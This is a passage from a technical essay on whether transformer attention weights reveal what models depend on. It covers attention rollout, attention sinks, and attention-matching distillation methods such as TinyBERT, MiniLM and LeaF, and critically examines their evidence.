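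Different attention weights can give the same head output. The worked example in the first section had values of 3, −1 and 4 and weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which gave an output of about 2.1. Weights of 0.17, 0.34 and 0.49 give the same output but put the largest weight on the third position instead of the first. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that such alternatives generally exist when a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 independent ways to shift the weights without changing the head's output.

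The proof shows that a weight pattern can contain a part that has no effect on the output. When Brunner and colleagues removed that part from BERT's attention, the peak on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared. The proof does not show that the model's queries and keys could produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised the same objection to the search in "Attention is not Explanation".

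### Positions that hold several words

In a transformer, as in a BiLSTM, the vector at each position comes to hold information from words other than the one the heatmap shows there. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector in BERT. The token at a vector's own position contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, a different token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

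The heatmap's labels do retain some meaning, because a linear transformation that the researchers fitted separately could still identify the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. In a late layer, the vector at the position of "waste" therefore usually still identifies "waste", but it also carries much other information. The heatmap shows the weight on that vector, but not which part of it the head used.

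Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the input words. Their method, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. Much of the running vector at each position, often called the residual stream, carries over unchanged from one layer to the next. Rollout allows for this by assuming that half of the new vector comes from attention and half from the old vector:

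$$A=\tfrac{1}{2}W_{\text{att}}+\tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Here $W_{\text{att}}$ is the table of attention weights, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which carries forward each position's own vector. Multiplying the combined matrices across layers gives each input token's total share. Suppose the second token in a two-token text attends to the first with weight 0.8 in layer 1 and 0.1 in layer 2, while the first attends only to itself. The layer 2 heatmap suggests that the first token barely matters, but rollout gives it a share of $0.05+0.95\times0.4=0.43$, mostly because the second position had already absorbed information from it in layer 1.

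Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token. They tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing the word with a placeholder and recording the change in the model's prediction. The table gives the average rank correlation between this importance and each attention measure.

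| Attention measure | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw attention in the higher layers was a poor guide to influence, and tracing it back through the layers helped a great deal. Tracing helped much less in a larger model that classified film reviews. In its last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, compared with 0.13 and 0.14 for two tracing methods, rollout and flow.

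One weakness of rollout is that it assumes an equal split. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much of each new vector in BERT comes from other positions. The share would be 97% based on attention weights alone and 49% under rollout's assumption. When they included the value vectors, the residual stream and the rescaling step that follows, it averaged 19%. It ranged from about 1% to 61%, so no fixed split could be right everywhere.

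This is consistent with the finding that a token's own share drops to 30.6% after one layer, because the two measurements combine the other tokens' effects differently. Brunner and colleagues measured the size of each other token's effect separately and summed the sizes. Kobayashi and colleagues first added the other tokens' vectors together, which lets opposing contributions cancel, and then measured the length of the result.

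Rollout also does not depend on which answer the model gives. *AtMan* (2023) compared rollout with a method that changes the attention to each part of the input and observes the effect on the output. When the task was to locate the relevant passage in a question-answering dataset, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, and the intervention had 73.7. Abnar and Zuidema had designed rollout for models that attend in both directions, and they warned that it would favour the first tokens in models that attend only backwards. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses the method but states that words such as "influence" refer to the rollout calculation, not to what happens to the model's internal vectors.

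### Attention sinks

Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no position holds anything relevant to that head. The excess weight tends to go to a few tokens, called attention sinks, that carry little information and usually include the first token in the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little.

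Sinks take up much of the attention in current models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B on a typical prompt went to the token that marks the start of the text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that 99% of heads in Llama 3 8B and 77% in GPT-2 XL gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. In Llama 3 8B the figure was still 91% when the text was random tokens, so the meaning of the first word can hardly be the reason. No sinks appeared when they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1.

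The value vectors at sinks are usually very short. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) sets out why this makes a head nearly idle. By the triangle inequality, the length of a head's output cannot exceed the weighted sum of the value vectors' lengths:

$$\|o_s\|\le\sum_t \alpha_{s,t}\|v_t\|$$

If a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, and all the other value vectors have length 1, the head's output has a length of at most 0.28, so the head changes the running vector very little.

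A head can be idle in this way on some inputs and active on others. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start of the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the starting token the shortest. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) identifies a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Averaging attention over many heads or texts therefore mixes weights that affect the output with weights that barely affect it. A student could also match much of its teacher's attention just by reproducing the sinks.

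A head can have a varied attention pattern and still produce almost no output, so looking for attention sinks doesn't find every inactive head. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) set the outputs of selected heads to zero in 14 models while the models answered a broad multiple-choice exam. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads, choosing the heads separately for each input, and keep accuracy within about one percentage point of the original. The magnitude of a head's output best predicted which heads could be removed. Looking only for attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads.

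A model can depend on having a sink even though the sink token's meaning does not affect the answer. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to the vectors at other positions. It spread much further when they removed the starting token, which suggests that the sink keeps a deep model from blending its tokens too much. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) finds that the value vectors at sinks are short but structured, and proposes that they add a shared bias to every position.

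Recent work has begun to explain why heads attend to sinks. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the first attention layer marks the first token as different from the rest, and a small set of neurons then makes its vector very long. Switching off those neurons shortened the vector. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds that the sink forms within two layers even without a special starting token. It also describes an experiment in which an ordinary token in the middle of a text became a sink when researchers prevented it from attending to anything before it, but not when they only lengthened its vector. The token received the weight because it was isolated, which a reader could not tell from the heatmap.

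### Work outside the attention weights

The feed-forward networks between attention steps cannot move information between positions, but they can amplify what came from one word and suppress what came from another. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the measurement of vector lengths to these networks and finds that they change how much each word contributes, both in models like BERT and in models that predict the next word. Lopardo and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer in a simplified setting could perform almost optimally with equal attention weights everywhere, because its other parts compensated.

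In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya ran an experiment on the link between attention weight and model behaviour. They asked whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model retain context across a clause. If these tokens help because of the attention they receive, giving them more attention should improve the model's predictions.

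The experiment added a fixed number $\delta$ to the attention score of every function word before the softmax, in every head of every layer. With $\delta=2$, the average weight on function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in Llama 3.2 1B. The effects on prediction were as follows:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the extra attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
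| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | Harm, up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Gains of up to 2.8 points at short distances, losses of up to 1.5 at long ones |

The function words did matter in some models. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries hurt predictions less than inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words help through the information their vectors accumulate, not through the amount of attention they receive.

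The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. It applied the same bias to all heads at once, so harmful changes in some heads could have obscured useful changes in a few others. The results for both Llama models rest on two seeds, and Dangal and Shakya call the finding of harm to the larger model preliminary. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where an attention sink might have absorbed the effect.

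Even the shift at five tokens, a rise of 16 to 24%, is surprisingly small unless function words already held most of the weight, because adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. The check may also have included words that received no bias, since the starting value for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, is the same as the paper's average for all tokens at that distance.

The experiment is good evidence that a higher average weight does not bring a proportionate gain in influence, but it does not show whether the existing weights matter. Training may already have given function words about as much weight as is useful. Adding more would then not help, even if removing their existing weight would do serious damage.

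Dangal and Shakya also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not determine how well a model recalls a name from earlier in a text. Their evidence is that, at a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials and Llama 3.2 1B did so in 58.5%. But attention falls more steeply in the Llama model, so its worse recall is what one would expect if attention did affect recall.

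### Heads whose attention matters

The best evidence for attention as an explanation comes from studies of particular heads on particular tasks. The standard example is the induction head. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and reaches "Ada" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reports that removing these heads from small models made the models much worse at using earlier text to predict later text, though its evidence for large models was more indirect. The paper also explains how this attention pattern arises. A head in an earlier layer writes into each position which token came before it, and the induction head attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one.

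In a second example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, also from 2022, by Kevin Wang and colleagues, traces how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Several heads attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. Other heads respond to the repetition of "John" and change the copying heads' queries so that the copying heads attend less to "John". The researchers established these roles by replacing activations with ones from other sentences and observing how the model's preference between the two names changed.

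The same study also found heads that attend to "Mary" just as the copying heads do but make "Mary" less likely. Attention weights alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of head, because the heads differ in what they do with the value vector. When the researchers removed the main copying heads, other heads partly compensated for the loss. Removing a head can therefore understate its importance in the intact model.

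Attention knockout tests whether a model's prediction depends on particular attention weights. It sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero, so one position can no longer draw on another. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings, Filippova and Globerson, 2023) applied the method to factual recall. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the company's name across a band of neighbouring layers. This sharply reduced the probability of the right answer, "Apple", in some bands but made little difference in others, so the answer depended on attention to the name only at certain depths. Much of the information that attention carried came from feed-forward networks in earlier layers, which had added facts about the company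 to the vector at its name.

### When a weight is evidence of dependence

Suppose a transformer is judging a film review and one of its heads gives the word "waste" an attention weight of 0.8. This weight is some evidence that the verdict depends on "waste" if three other conditions hold. First, the vector that the head takes from that position must be long enough to matter, which rules out most attention sinks. Second, the vector's relevant content must come from "waste" and not from other words that earlier layers mixed in. Third, later layers must use the head's output in a way that changes the verdict.

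The first of these is easy to check from the model's internal vectors, but the other two require interventions. Replacing "waste" with a neutral word tests whether the verdict depends on the word by any route, and blocking the head's attention to that position tests whether it depends on this particular route. If only the replacement changes the verdict, the model uses the word but can do without the route highlighted in the heatmap. If only the block changes it, the model needs something from that position other than the word itself, as with a sink. If both change it, the head probably carries information from "waste" to the verdict, though replacing the word while keeping the head's original output would test this more directly.

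Nobody can run these tests on every prediction, but once a head has passed them on many similar texts, its attention weights are reasonable evidence of influence in new texts of the same kind. The test results do not support the same conclusion for other heads, for attention averaged over a whole layer, or for texts on which the head may be idle.

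## How a student's attention is matched to a teacher's

Premise 2 is that training makes the student's attention match the teacher's. How closely they match depends on what the training loss compares, because the loss can fall to zero while quantities it leaves out still differ. Methods with similar names compare quite different quantities, and some, like *Learning to Focus*, match outputs rather than attention weights.

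### From image maps to attention weights

The idea comes from image classifiers that had no attention heads. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, worked with convolutional networks, whose layers each produce a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to a different visual feature. The researchers collapsed the stack $A$ into one map by squaring every activation and adding across the $C$ channels, then trained the student to match the teacher's map:

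$$Q=\sum_{c=1}^{C}|A_c|^2,\qquad L=L_{\text{labels}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j\left\|\frac{Q_S^j}{\|Q_S^j\|}-\frac{Q_T^j}{\|Q_T^j\|}\right\|$$

Here $j$ runs over the chosen pairs of layers, $S$ and $T$ stand for student and teacher, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the matching. Zagoruyko and Komodakis state their assumption that the size of an activation indicates its importance. The map also doesn't show which channel was active. If the teacher's activations at one spot are 3 in a channel for fur and 0 in a channel for wheels, and the student's are 0 and 3, both maps have the value 9 there. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also tried matching gradients with respect to the pixels, which come closer to measuring what the output depends on.

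Hernandez and colleagues use activation-based attention maps, which they write "provide insights into the reasoning process of the model". A sum of squared activations is weak evidence for this claim because it shows where a layer was active but not what it detected there.

The map loss can make the maps agree more closely. Balachandran and Prashant (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*, compared it with output matching alone on small photographs. For one student, the map loss brought the deepest matched map closer to the teacher's on all 2,025 images they compared. In the examples they chose for display, the error fell from 0.0073 to 0.00023. But that student's accuracy was 0.24 percentage points lower on average than with output matching alone.

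Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, applied the idea to transformers. Their four-layer student and its teacher, the 12-layer BERT, both have 12 heads per layer, so each student head can copy the teacher head with the same number. For $h$ heads, the loss is

$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathrm{MSE}(A_i^S,A_i^T)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. $A_i$ is now the table of a head's scores before the softmax, not its attention weights. Jiao and colleagues found that the student trained faster and performed better this way. Matching scores is stricter than matching weights, because this loss also penalises a uniform shift in one query's scores, which has no effect on the weights.

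TinyBERT also matches word vectors, hidden states and outputs. Removing only the attention term lowered the average score on four language-understanding test sets from 75.6 to 71.0. The researchers matched attention to pass on the knowledge of grammar and of which words refer to the same thing that earlier work had found in BERT's attention. They don't claim that the student is more interpretable. The last stage of training uses only the output loss, so the student's attention can drift away from the teacher's.

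Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *MiniLM*, compared the attention weights themselves, but only in the last layer of each model. For a text of $n$ tokens, their first term is

$$L_{\text{AT}}=\frac{1}{hn}\sum_{a=1}^{h}\sum_{s=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\alpha^{T}_{a,s}\,\|\,\alpha^{S}_{a,s}\big)$$

where $\alpha_{a,s}$ is the set of weights that head $a$ gives when it gathers information for position $s$. A second term addresses the value vectors, which premise 3 overlooks. It takes the dot product of every pair of value vectors in a head, applies a softmax to each row of the resulting table, and compares the two models' tables with the KL divergence. Without this term, a six-layer student's score on a question-answering test fell from 72.4 to 71.0.

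The term constrains only how the value vectors relate to one another. Applying the same rotation to all of the student's value vectors would leave their dot products and the loss unchanged, although later layers might respond quite differently to the rotated vectors. MiniLM, like TinyBERT, is meant to produce a smaller model with good scores, and its reason for copying attention is that attention captures linguistic information.

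### Heads, layers and tokenizers that don't correspond

The attention losses of TinyBERT and MiniLM require the student to have as many heads per layer as its teacher, as *LEAF* (2025) points out. A smaller model often has fewer. *MiniLMv2* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2020) removed this requirement by joining the vectors of all heads end to end and cutting the result into the same number of pieces for both models. With a large teacher, the 768 numbers of a 12-head student are cut into 64 pieces of 12 numbers each, so some pieces combine parts of two heads.

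MiniLMv2 compares queries with queries, keys with keys and values with values. It no longer compares queries with keys, the step that produces attention weights. Suppose a teacher's query is (1, 0) and two of its keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the head attends more to the first position. If the student has the same keys but all its queries are rotated by 90 degrees, this query becomes (0, 1) and the student's head attends more to the second position. The query–query and key–key products are the same in both models, so the loss could be zero while the models attend to different words.

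Another solution is to train each student head to match a combination of several teacher heads. *Towards Long-window Anchoring in Vision-Language Model Distillation* (2025) trains a student head's queries to approximate a weighted sum of the teacher heads' queries, and its keys to approximate a sum of their keys with the same weights. Multiplying these two sums also multiplies one teacher head's queries by another's keys, which the teacher never does. A student head could therefore match its targets exactly and still have an attention pattern that no teacher head has.

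The simplest solution is to average each model's attention weights over all its heads and match the averages. Suppose one teacher head gives "not" a weight of 0.9 and "waste" 0.1, while a second head does the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each word. If both of a student's heads give each word 0.5, its average is the same and the loss is zero, even though neither student head favors one word as each teacher head does.

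Averaging would lose little if the heads mostly duplicated one another. *Optimizing Knowledge Distillation in Transformers* (2025) argues that they partly do, citing three randomly selected heads from a layer of GPT2-XL whose patterns look very similar on one sample text. But heads with similar patterns are not necessarily redundant. In GPT-2 small, not all the heads that attended to "Mary" made that name more likely.

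Experiments on head outputs also suggest that the way heads are paired matters. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains students to align these outputs with the teacher's. On a task of tracking entities through a text, a model with a billion parameters scored 0.77 with heads paired by function and 0.74 with whole layers aligned. Random pairing made performance worse. Ordinary output distillation scored 0.76, though, so careful pairing gained very little over not aligning the heads.

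Matching also requires choosing which of the teacher's layers the student copies. TinyBERT's four layers copy the teacher's layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, this spacing scored 50.8, against 35.9 for copying the top four layers and 38.5 for the bottom four. MiniLM's six-layer student averaged 81.9 when it matched only the last layer and 81.3 when it matched layer by layer. For teachers with 24 layers, MiniLMv2 did better with layer 19 or 21 than with the last. These comparisons measure test scores, so they don't establish that the paired layers do the same work.

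The teacher and student may split text into tokens differently. If the teacher's tokenizer splits "forecasted" into "forecast" and "ed" but the student's keeps it as one token, their attention tables have different sizes and the loss cannot be computed entry by entry.

### Attention to key words at each step

Chen and colleagues avoid the tokenizer problem by adding up attention over words and steps. The teacher first writes a worked solution to each question. The method splits the question and solution into steps at the full stops and picks out the key words. In arithmetic problems these are the numbers, and in commonsense questions they are three to eight words that the teacher lists as important. Both models then read the same text. For each layer $l$, the method adds up the attention that the tokens $i$ of step $K$ give to the tokens $j$ of key word $P$:

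$$A_l[K,P]=\sum_{i\in K}\sum_{j\in P}\alpha^{(l)}_{i,j}$$

For a text with 5 steps and 13 numbers, every layer of either model gives a table of 5 rows and 13 columns, no matter how that model's tokenizer splits the words.

The models may also have different numbers of layers, so the method blends each model's tables into one, $A=\sum_l p_l A_l$. The teacher's layer weights $p_l$ favour layers whose attention differs most between neighbouring key words. When Llama 3 8B is the teacher, layers 13 to 15 of its 32 get nearly all the weight. A small trained component sets the student's layer weights. A softmax turns each row of the blended tables into a distribution over key words, and the attention loss averages the divergence over the $N$ steps:

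$$L_{\text{att}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(A^T_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(A^S_k)\big)$$

The full loss is $\tfrac12 L_{\text{answer}}+\tfrac12 L_{\text{solution}}+L_{\text{att}}$, where the first two terms train the student to write the answer and the worked solution.

This loss does not constrain attention to any other words, and because the student's layer weights are trainable, no particular layer has to resemble any layer of the teacher. The final softmax also distorts the comparison, because it is applied to sums that are already in units of attention. If a step gives two numbers total attention of 0.05 and 0.01, the softmax turns this fivefold preference into 0.51 and 0.49. The sums also grow with the number of tokens in a step. If a different tokenizer doubled the token count and each token attended as before, totals of 1 and 0.5 would become 2 and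 1, and the softmax outputs would change from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.73 and 0.27. The loss would then show a difference between two models that attend in the same way.

The rule for choosing the teacher's layers doesn't quite fit its purpose. Chen and colleagues want the layers in which attention shifts from one step to the next, but their formula compares neighbouring key words within a step, so a layer with the same uneven pattern at every step would score highly.

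With Qwen2.5 32B as the teacher and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama as the student, adding the attention loss to otherwise identical training raised accuracy from 59.5% to 68.5% on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, and from 13.8% to 16.9% on the harder GSM8K problems. The gains for GPT-2 Large were smaller. Its 1.5-point gain on SVAMP amounts to 3 of the 200 test problems, and its 21.0% accuracy on commonsense questions with five options is about what guessing would achieve.

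The choice of layers also mattered. With GPT-2 Medium as the student, the blend averaged 37.5% on two arithmetic sets, while ten fixed pairs of layers gave averages from 30.5% to 35.8%. Without the attention loss, the average was 29.1%.

One experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that attention plays a more limited role than encoding clues for reasoning, which is the role they propose. They took worked solutions from PaLM 540B and attention from Llama 3 8B as it processed those solutions. The attention loss still raised the average score on three arithmetic sets from 36.4% to 39.3%. Llama had not generated the solutions, so its attention could not have recorded the process that produced them. It may still have been a useful hint about which numbers belong with which step.

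The paper's examples show mixed results. In one problem, Dave wins 14 tickets, loses 2 and spends 10. The student trained without the attention loss mentioned the 10 but never subtracted it, while the attention-matched student correctly reached 2. In another, one coach buys 9 baseballs at $3 each and a second buys 8 basketballs at $14 each. The attention-matched student wrote down all four numbers but combined them wrongly and finished with "63 - 112 = 19", so using the right numbers doesn't guarantee the right operation. The paper's evidence that the student's attention came to resemble the teacher's is a set of heatmaps for two problems, which is weak support for premise 2.

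### A teacher that sees the solution

The methods described so far train the student on texts it didn't write. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (2026) instead uses on-policy training, which matches the student's attention to a teacher's on texts that the student writes. The paper describes the attention distributions as "structural reasoning patterns", which assumes premise 4.

Arib and colleagues use one model as both student and teacher. The student attempts a mathematics problem. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and it is given the problem, a verified solution and the student's attempt. At every token of the attempt, training compares the two models' next-token probabilities and their attention over the preceding text. The attention is averaged over the heads of the final layer.

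The teacher can attend to the solution, which the student cannot see. The method therefore removes the solution's share and scales up the rest. If $V_t$ is the set of positions that the student can see at step $t$, the target is

$$\tilde\alpha^T_t(i)=\frac{\alpha^T_t(i)}{\sum_{j\in V_t}\alpha^T_t(j)},\qquad i\in V_t$$

Suppose the teacher gives 0.6 of its attention to the solution, 0.3 to a condition in the problem and 0.1 to an earlier line of the attempt. The student's target is then 0.75 for the condition and 0.25 for the earlier line, which keeps their ratio at three to one. Arib and colleagues call this step projection. The attention loss at step $t$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the target and the student's attention:

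$$\ell_t=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\alpha^T_t\,\|\,M_t)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha^S_t\,\|\,M_t),\qquad M_t=\tfrac12(\tilde\alpha^T_t+\alpha^S_t)$$

For an attempt of $n$ tokens, the full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{token}}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell_t$$

with $\lambda=0.5$ in the main experiments.

Arib and colleagues prove that the projected target is closer to the teacher's full attention, by this divergence, than any other distribution the student could produce. It can still be a poor target. If the teacher puts 99% of its attention on the solution, projection rescales the remaining 1% into a full distribution, and the loss gives that step as much weight as any other. The teacher's prediction may also have relied on the discarded attention, as when it copies the next line from the solution, which the student cannot see. The remaining attention shows where a model that has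 seen the answer attends in the rest of the text.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on up to 30,000 problems and tested them on four sets of competition problems, with 12 attempts per problem. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Before training | Token loss only | Token and attention loss | Gain over token loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28.75 | 29.04 | 34.02 | 4.98 |
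| Qwen3 4B | 46.80 | 42.36 | 50.76 | 8.40 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.57 | 49.45 | 55.42 | 5.97 |

The gain over token-only training is largest for the 4B model partly because token-only training lowered that model's score by 4.44 points. Compared with the 4B model before training, the full method gained 3.96 points, its smallest improvement of the three model sizes.

Token-only training also made the 4B model's attempts much longer, from about 1,100 tokens to 6,100, while the attention-matched model's attempts stayed between 1,000 and 1,600. Some of the accuracy gap may come from answers that were cut off by the token limit. When the researchers raised the limit at test time from 16,000 to 38,000 tokens, the gap narrowed from 8.40 to 5.81 points.

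### More matching, lower scores

Arib and colleagues found that the 1.7B model did worse when it matched more layers of the teacher's attention. Matching only the last layer gave an average of 34.02, compared with 32.54 for the last two layers and 31.04 for the last three. If the teacher's attention carried its reasoning, one might expect copying more of it to help. They suggest that attention in the final layer is most closely connected to the next token, while earlier layers show broader patterns.

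Matching more layers also reduced the weight of the last layer's loss, because the method averages the layers' losses. That doesn't seem to be the main cause of the lower score, however. With two layers, the last layer's loss has an effective weight of 0.25, and a separate run that matched only the last layer at that weight scored 33.75. Adding the second-to-last layer therefore appears to have lowered the score by about 1.2 points.

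Increasing the weight on the attention loss also lowered the average score, from 34.02 at $\lambda = 0.5$ to 32.85 at $\lambda = 1$ and 31.82 at $\lambda = 2$. Training with the attention loss alone scored 30.97, which is better than training with the token loss alone but well below training with both. These results fit the view that attention is a helpful side signal better than the view that it is the reasoning itself, though they come from one small model and a crude average over heads.

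The natural control would be a student trained on uninformative attention targets, such as equal weights or the teacher's weights in shuffled order. If that student improved as much as one trained on the teacher's actual attention, the content of the teacher's attention could not explain the gain. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Arib and colleagues include this control.

An appendix by Arib and colleagues comes closest to testing an arbitrary target. Instead of removing the teacher's attention to the solution, they moved it to positions in the problem statement. Moving it in proportion to the teacher's attention there gave an average of 31.39, while moving it to shuffled positions gave 32.15. Projection scored higher than both, at 34.02, but the shuffled version kept 3.11 of the 4.98 points that projection gained over token-only training. This suggests that much of the benefit survives when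 part of the target is arbitrary. It doesn't show that any target would work, because only the moved share was random.

Another appendix reports how far the 4B student's attention was from its target. The divergence averaged 0.0055 over the first 20 training steps and 0.0029 over the last 20, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Two distributions would have a divergence of 0.0055 if they agreed on 99.2% of the weight and put the other 0.8% on different tokens. Teacher and student began as the same model, so their averaged attention already agreed almost completely, and training roughly halved a very small difference. Premise 2 therefore holds here, but mostly because of how the experiment started. The researchers plot this divergence only for the full method, so the attention loss may not account for all of the decline. Because the teacher is the student's own starting point, the loss may help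 partly by keeping the student from drifting away from it.

Arib and colleagues explain their student's better answers by what it attends to, though they don't claim that it is more interpretable. One problem asks for the smallest positive $m$ for which $m^4+1$ is divisible by $17^2$. The untrained model answered 155, the token-only model 134 and the attention-matched model 110, which is correct. They attribute the correct answer to the attention loss, which they say gave the student extra guidance on its earlier calculations. Their evidence is the text of the three attempts. Testing the explanation would require blocking the student's attention to those calculations and seeing whether it still reached 110.

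## Causal attention distillation examined

Guo and colleagues claim more for their method, LeaF, than most researchers who match attention weights directly. In *Learning to Focus*, they call the student more interpretable and also say that LeaF helps it "capture true causal dependencies". They support the causal claim with a causal graph and a formula.

LeaF grew out of a comparison of teacher and student gradients. In one mathematics problem about barter, a key fact is the exchange rate between blueberries and zucchinis. The teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, had large gradients on the words stating this rate, while the gradients of a one-billion-parameter student were more spread out. Guo and colleagues inferred that distracting words were misleading the student. LeaF therefore looks for such words in the training problems, deletes them, and trains the student on both the original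 and the shortened problems.

### Finding suspect tokens

The search covers training problems that the teacher solves and the student gets wrong. For each token $x_i$, LeaF computes how fast each model's loss $\ell$ changes when the input at that token changes slightly. It then rescales the results so that each model's values run from 0 to 1 within the problem:

$$g_i=\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\right|,\qquad \hat g_i=\frac{g_i-\min_j g_j}{\max_j g_j-\min_j g_j}$$

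The rescaling is necessary because gradients can differ greatly in size between a large model and a small one. The absolute value discards the sign, so a high score means the loss is sensitive to the token, whether the token helps or hurts.

LeaF next subtracts the student's score from the teacher's, rescales the differences from 0 to 1 in the same way, and flags every token at or below a threshold $\tau$:

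$$\Delta_i=\hat g_i^{T}-\hat g_i^{S},\qquad \frac{\Delta_i-\min_j\Delta_j}{\max_j\Delta_j-\min_j\Delta_j}\le\tau$$

Suppose a problem has four tokens, with teacher gradients of 0.2, 0.1, 1.1 and 0.6 and student gradients of 2, 10, 6 and 4. After the first rescaling, the teacher's scores are 0.1, 0, 1 and 0.5, and the student's are 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The differences are 0.1, −1, 0.5 and 0.25, which the second rescaling turns into 0.73, 0, 1 and 0.83. With a threshold of 0.1, LeaF flags the second token, which has the student's highest score and the teacher's lowest.

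The second rescaling always gives the smallest difference a score of 0, so LeaF flags at least one token in almost every problem, however similar the two models are. If the teacher's rescaled scores are 0, 0.50 and 1 and the student's are 0, 0.51 and 1, LeaF flags the middle token because of a difference of 0.01. Guo and colleagues describe a flagged token as one that gets significant attention from the student and negligible attention from the teacher, but the teacher's score for this token is 0.50.

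"Attention" in that description means gradient sensitivity, and the calculation uses no attention weights. That isn't a weakness in itself, because a gradient reflects a token's influence by every route through the model, including value vectors and feed-forward networks, whereas an attention weight belongs to one head. But evidence about gradients is not evidence about attention weights, or vice versa. Jain and Wallace found that the two often rank words quite differently in BiLSTM classifiers.

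A gradient also measures the effect of a tiny change, which can differ from the effect of removing a word. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCD*, adapt causal distillation to models that read both images and text. They too use gradients to pick tokens, but caution that a high gradient score does not establish that a token determines the prediction, so they also test the tokens they pick.

### The deletion test

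LeaF tests a flagged span by deleting it, and counts the span as "confounding" only if both models then answer the problem correctly. Since the student got the original problem wrong, a span passes only if deleting it corrects the student's answer.

The test is the strongest part of the method because it changes the input and observes the result, and neither a gradient nor an attention weight can substitute for that. It also helps prevent LeaF from deleting essential facts. If LeaF removed the number of pens from a problem about the price of pens, the teacher would usually fail to solve it and LeaF would reject the deletion.

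It is less clear why the student succeeds after a deletion. The deleted span may have misled it, but small models can be fragile, and almost any change of wording might change the answer, sometimes to the right one. Trying several spans makes a lucky success more likely. If each arbitrary deletion had an independent 10% chance of correcting the answer, a problem with five candidate spans would have a 41% chance of producing at least one "confounding" span.

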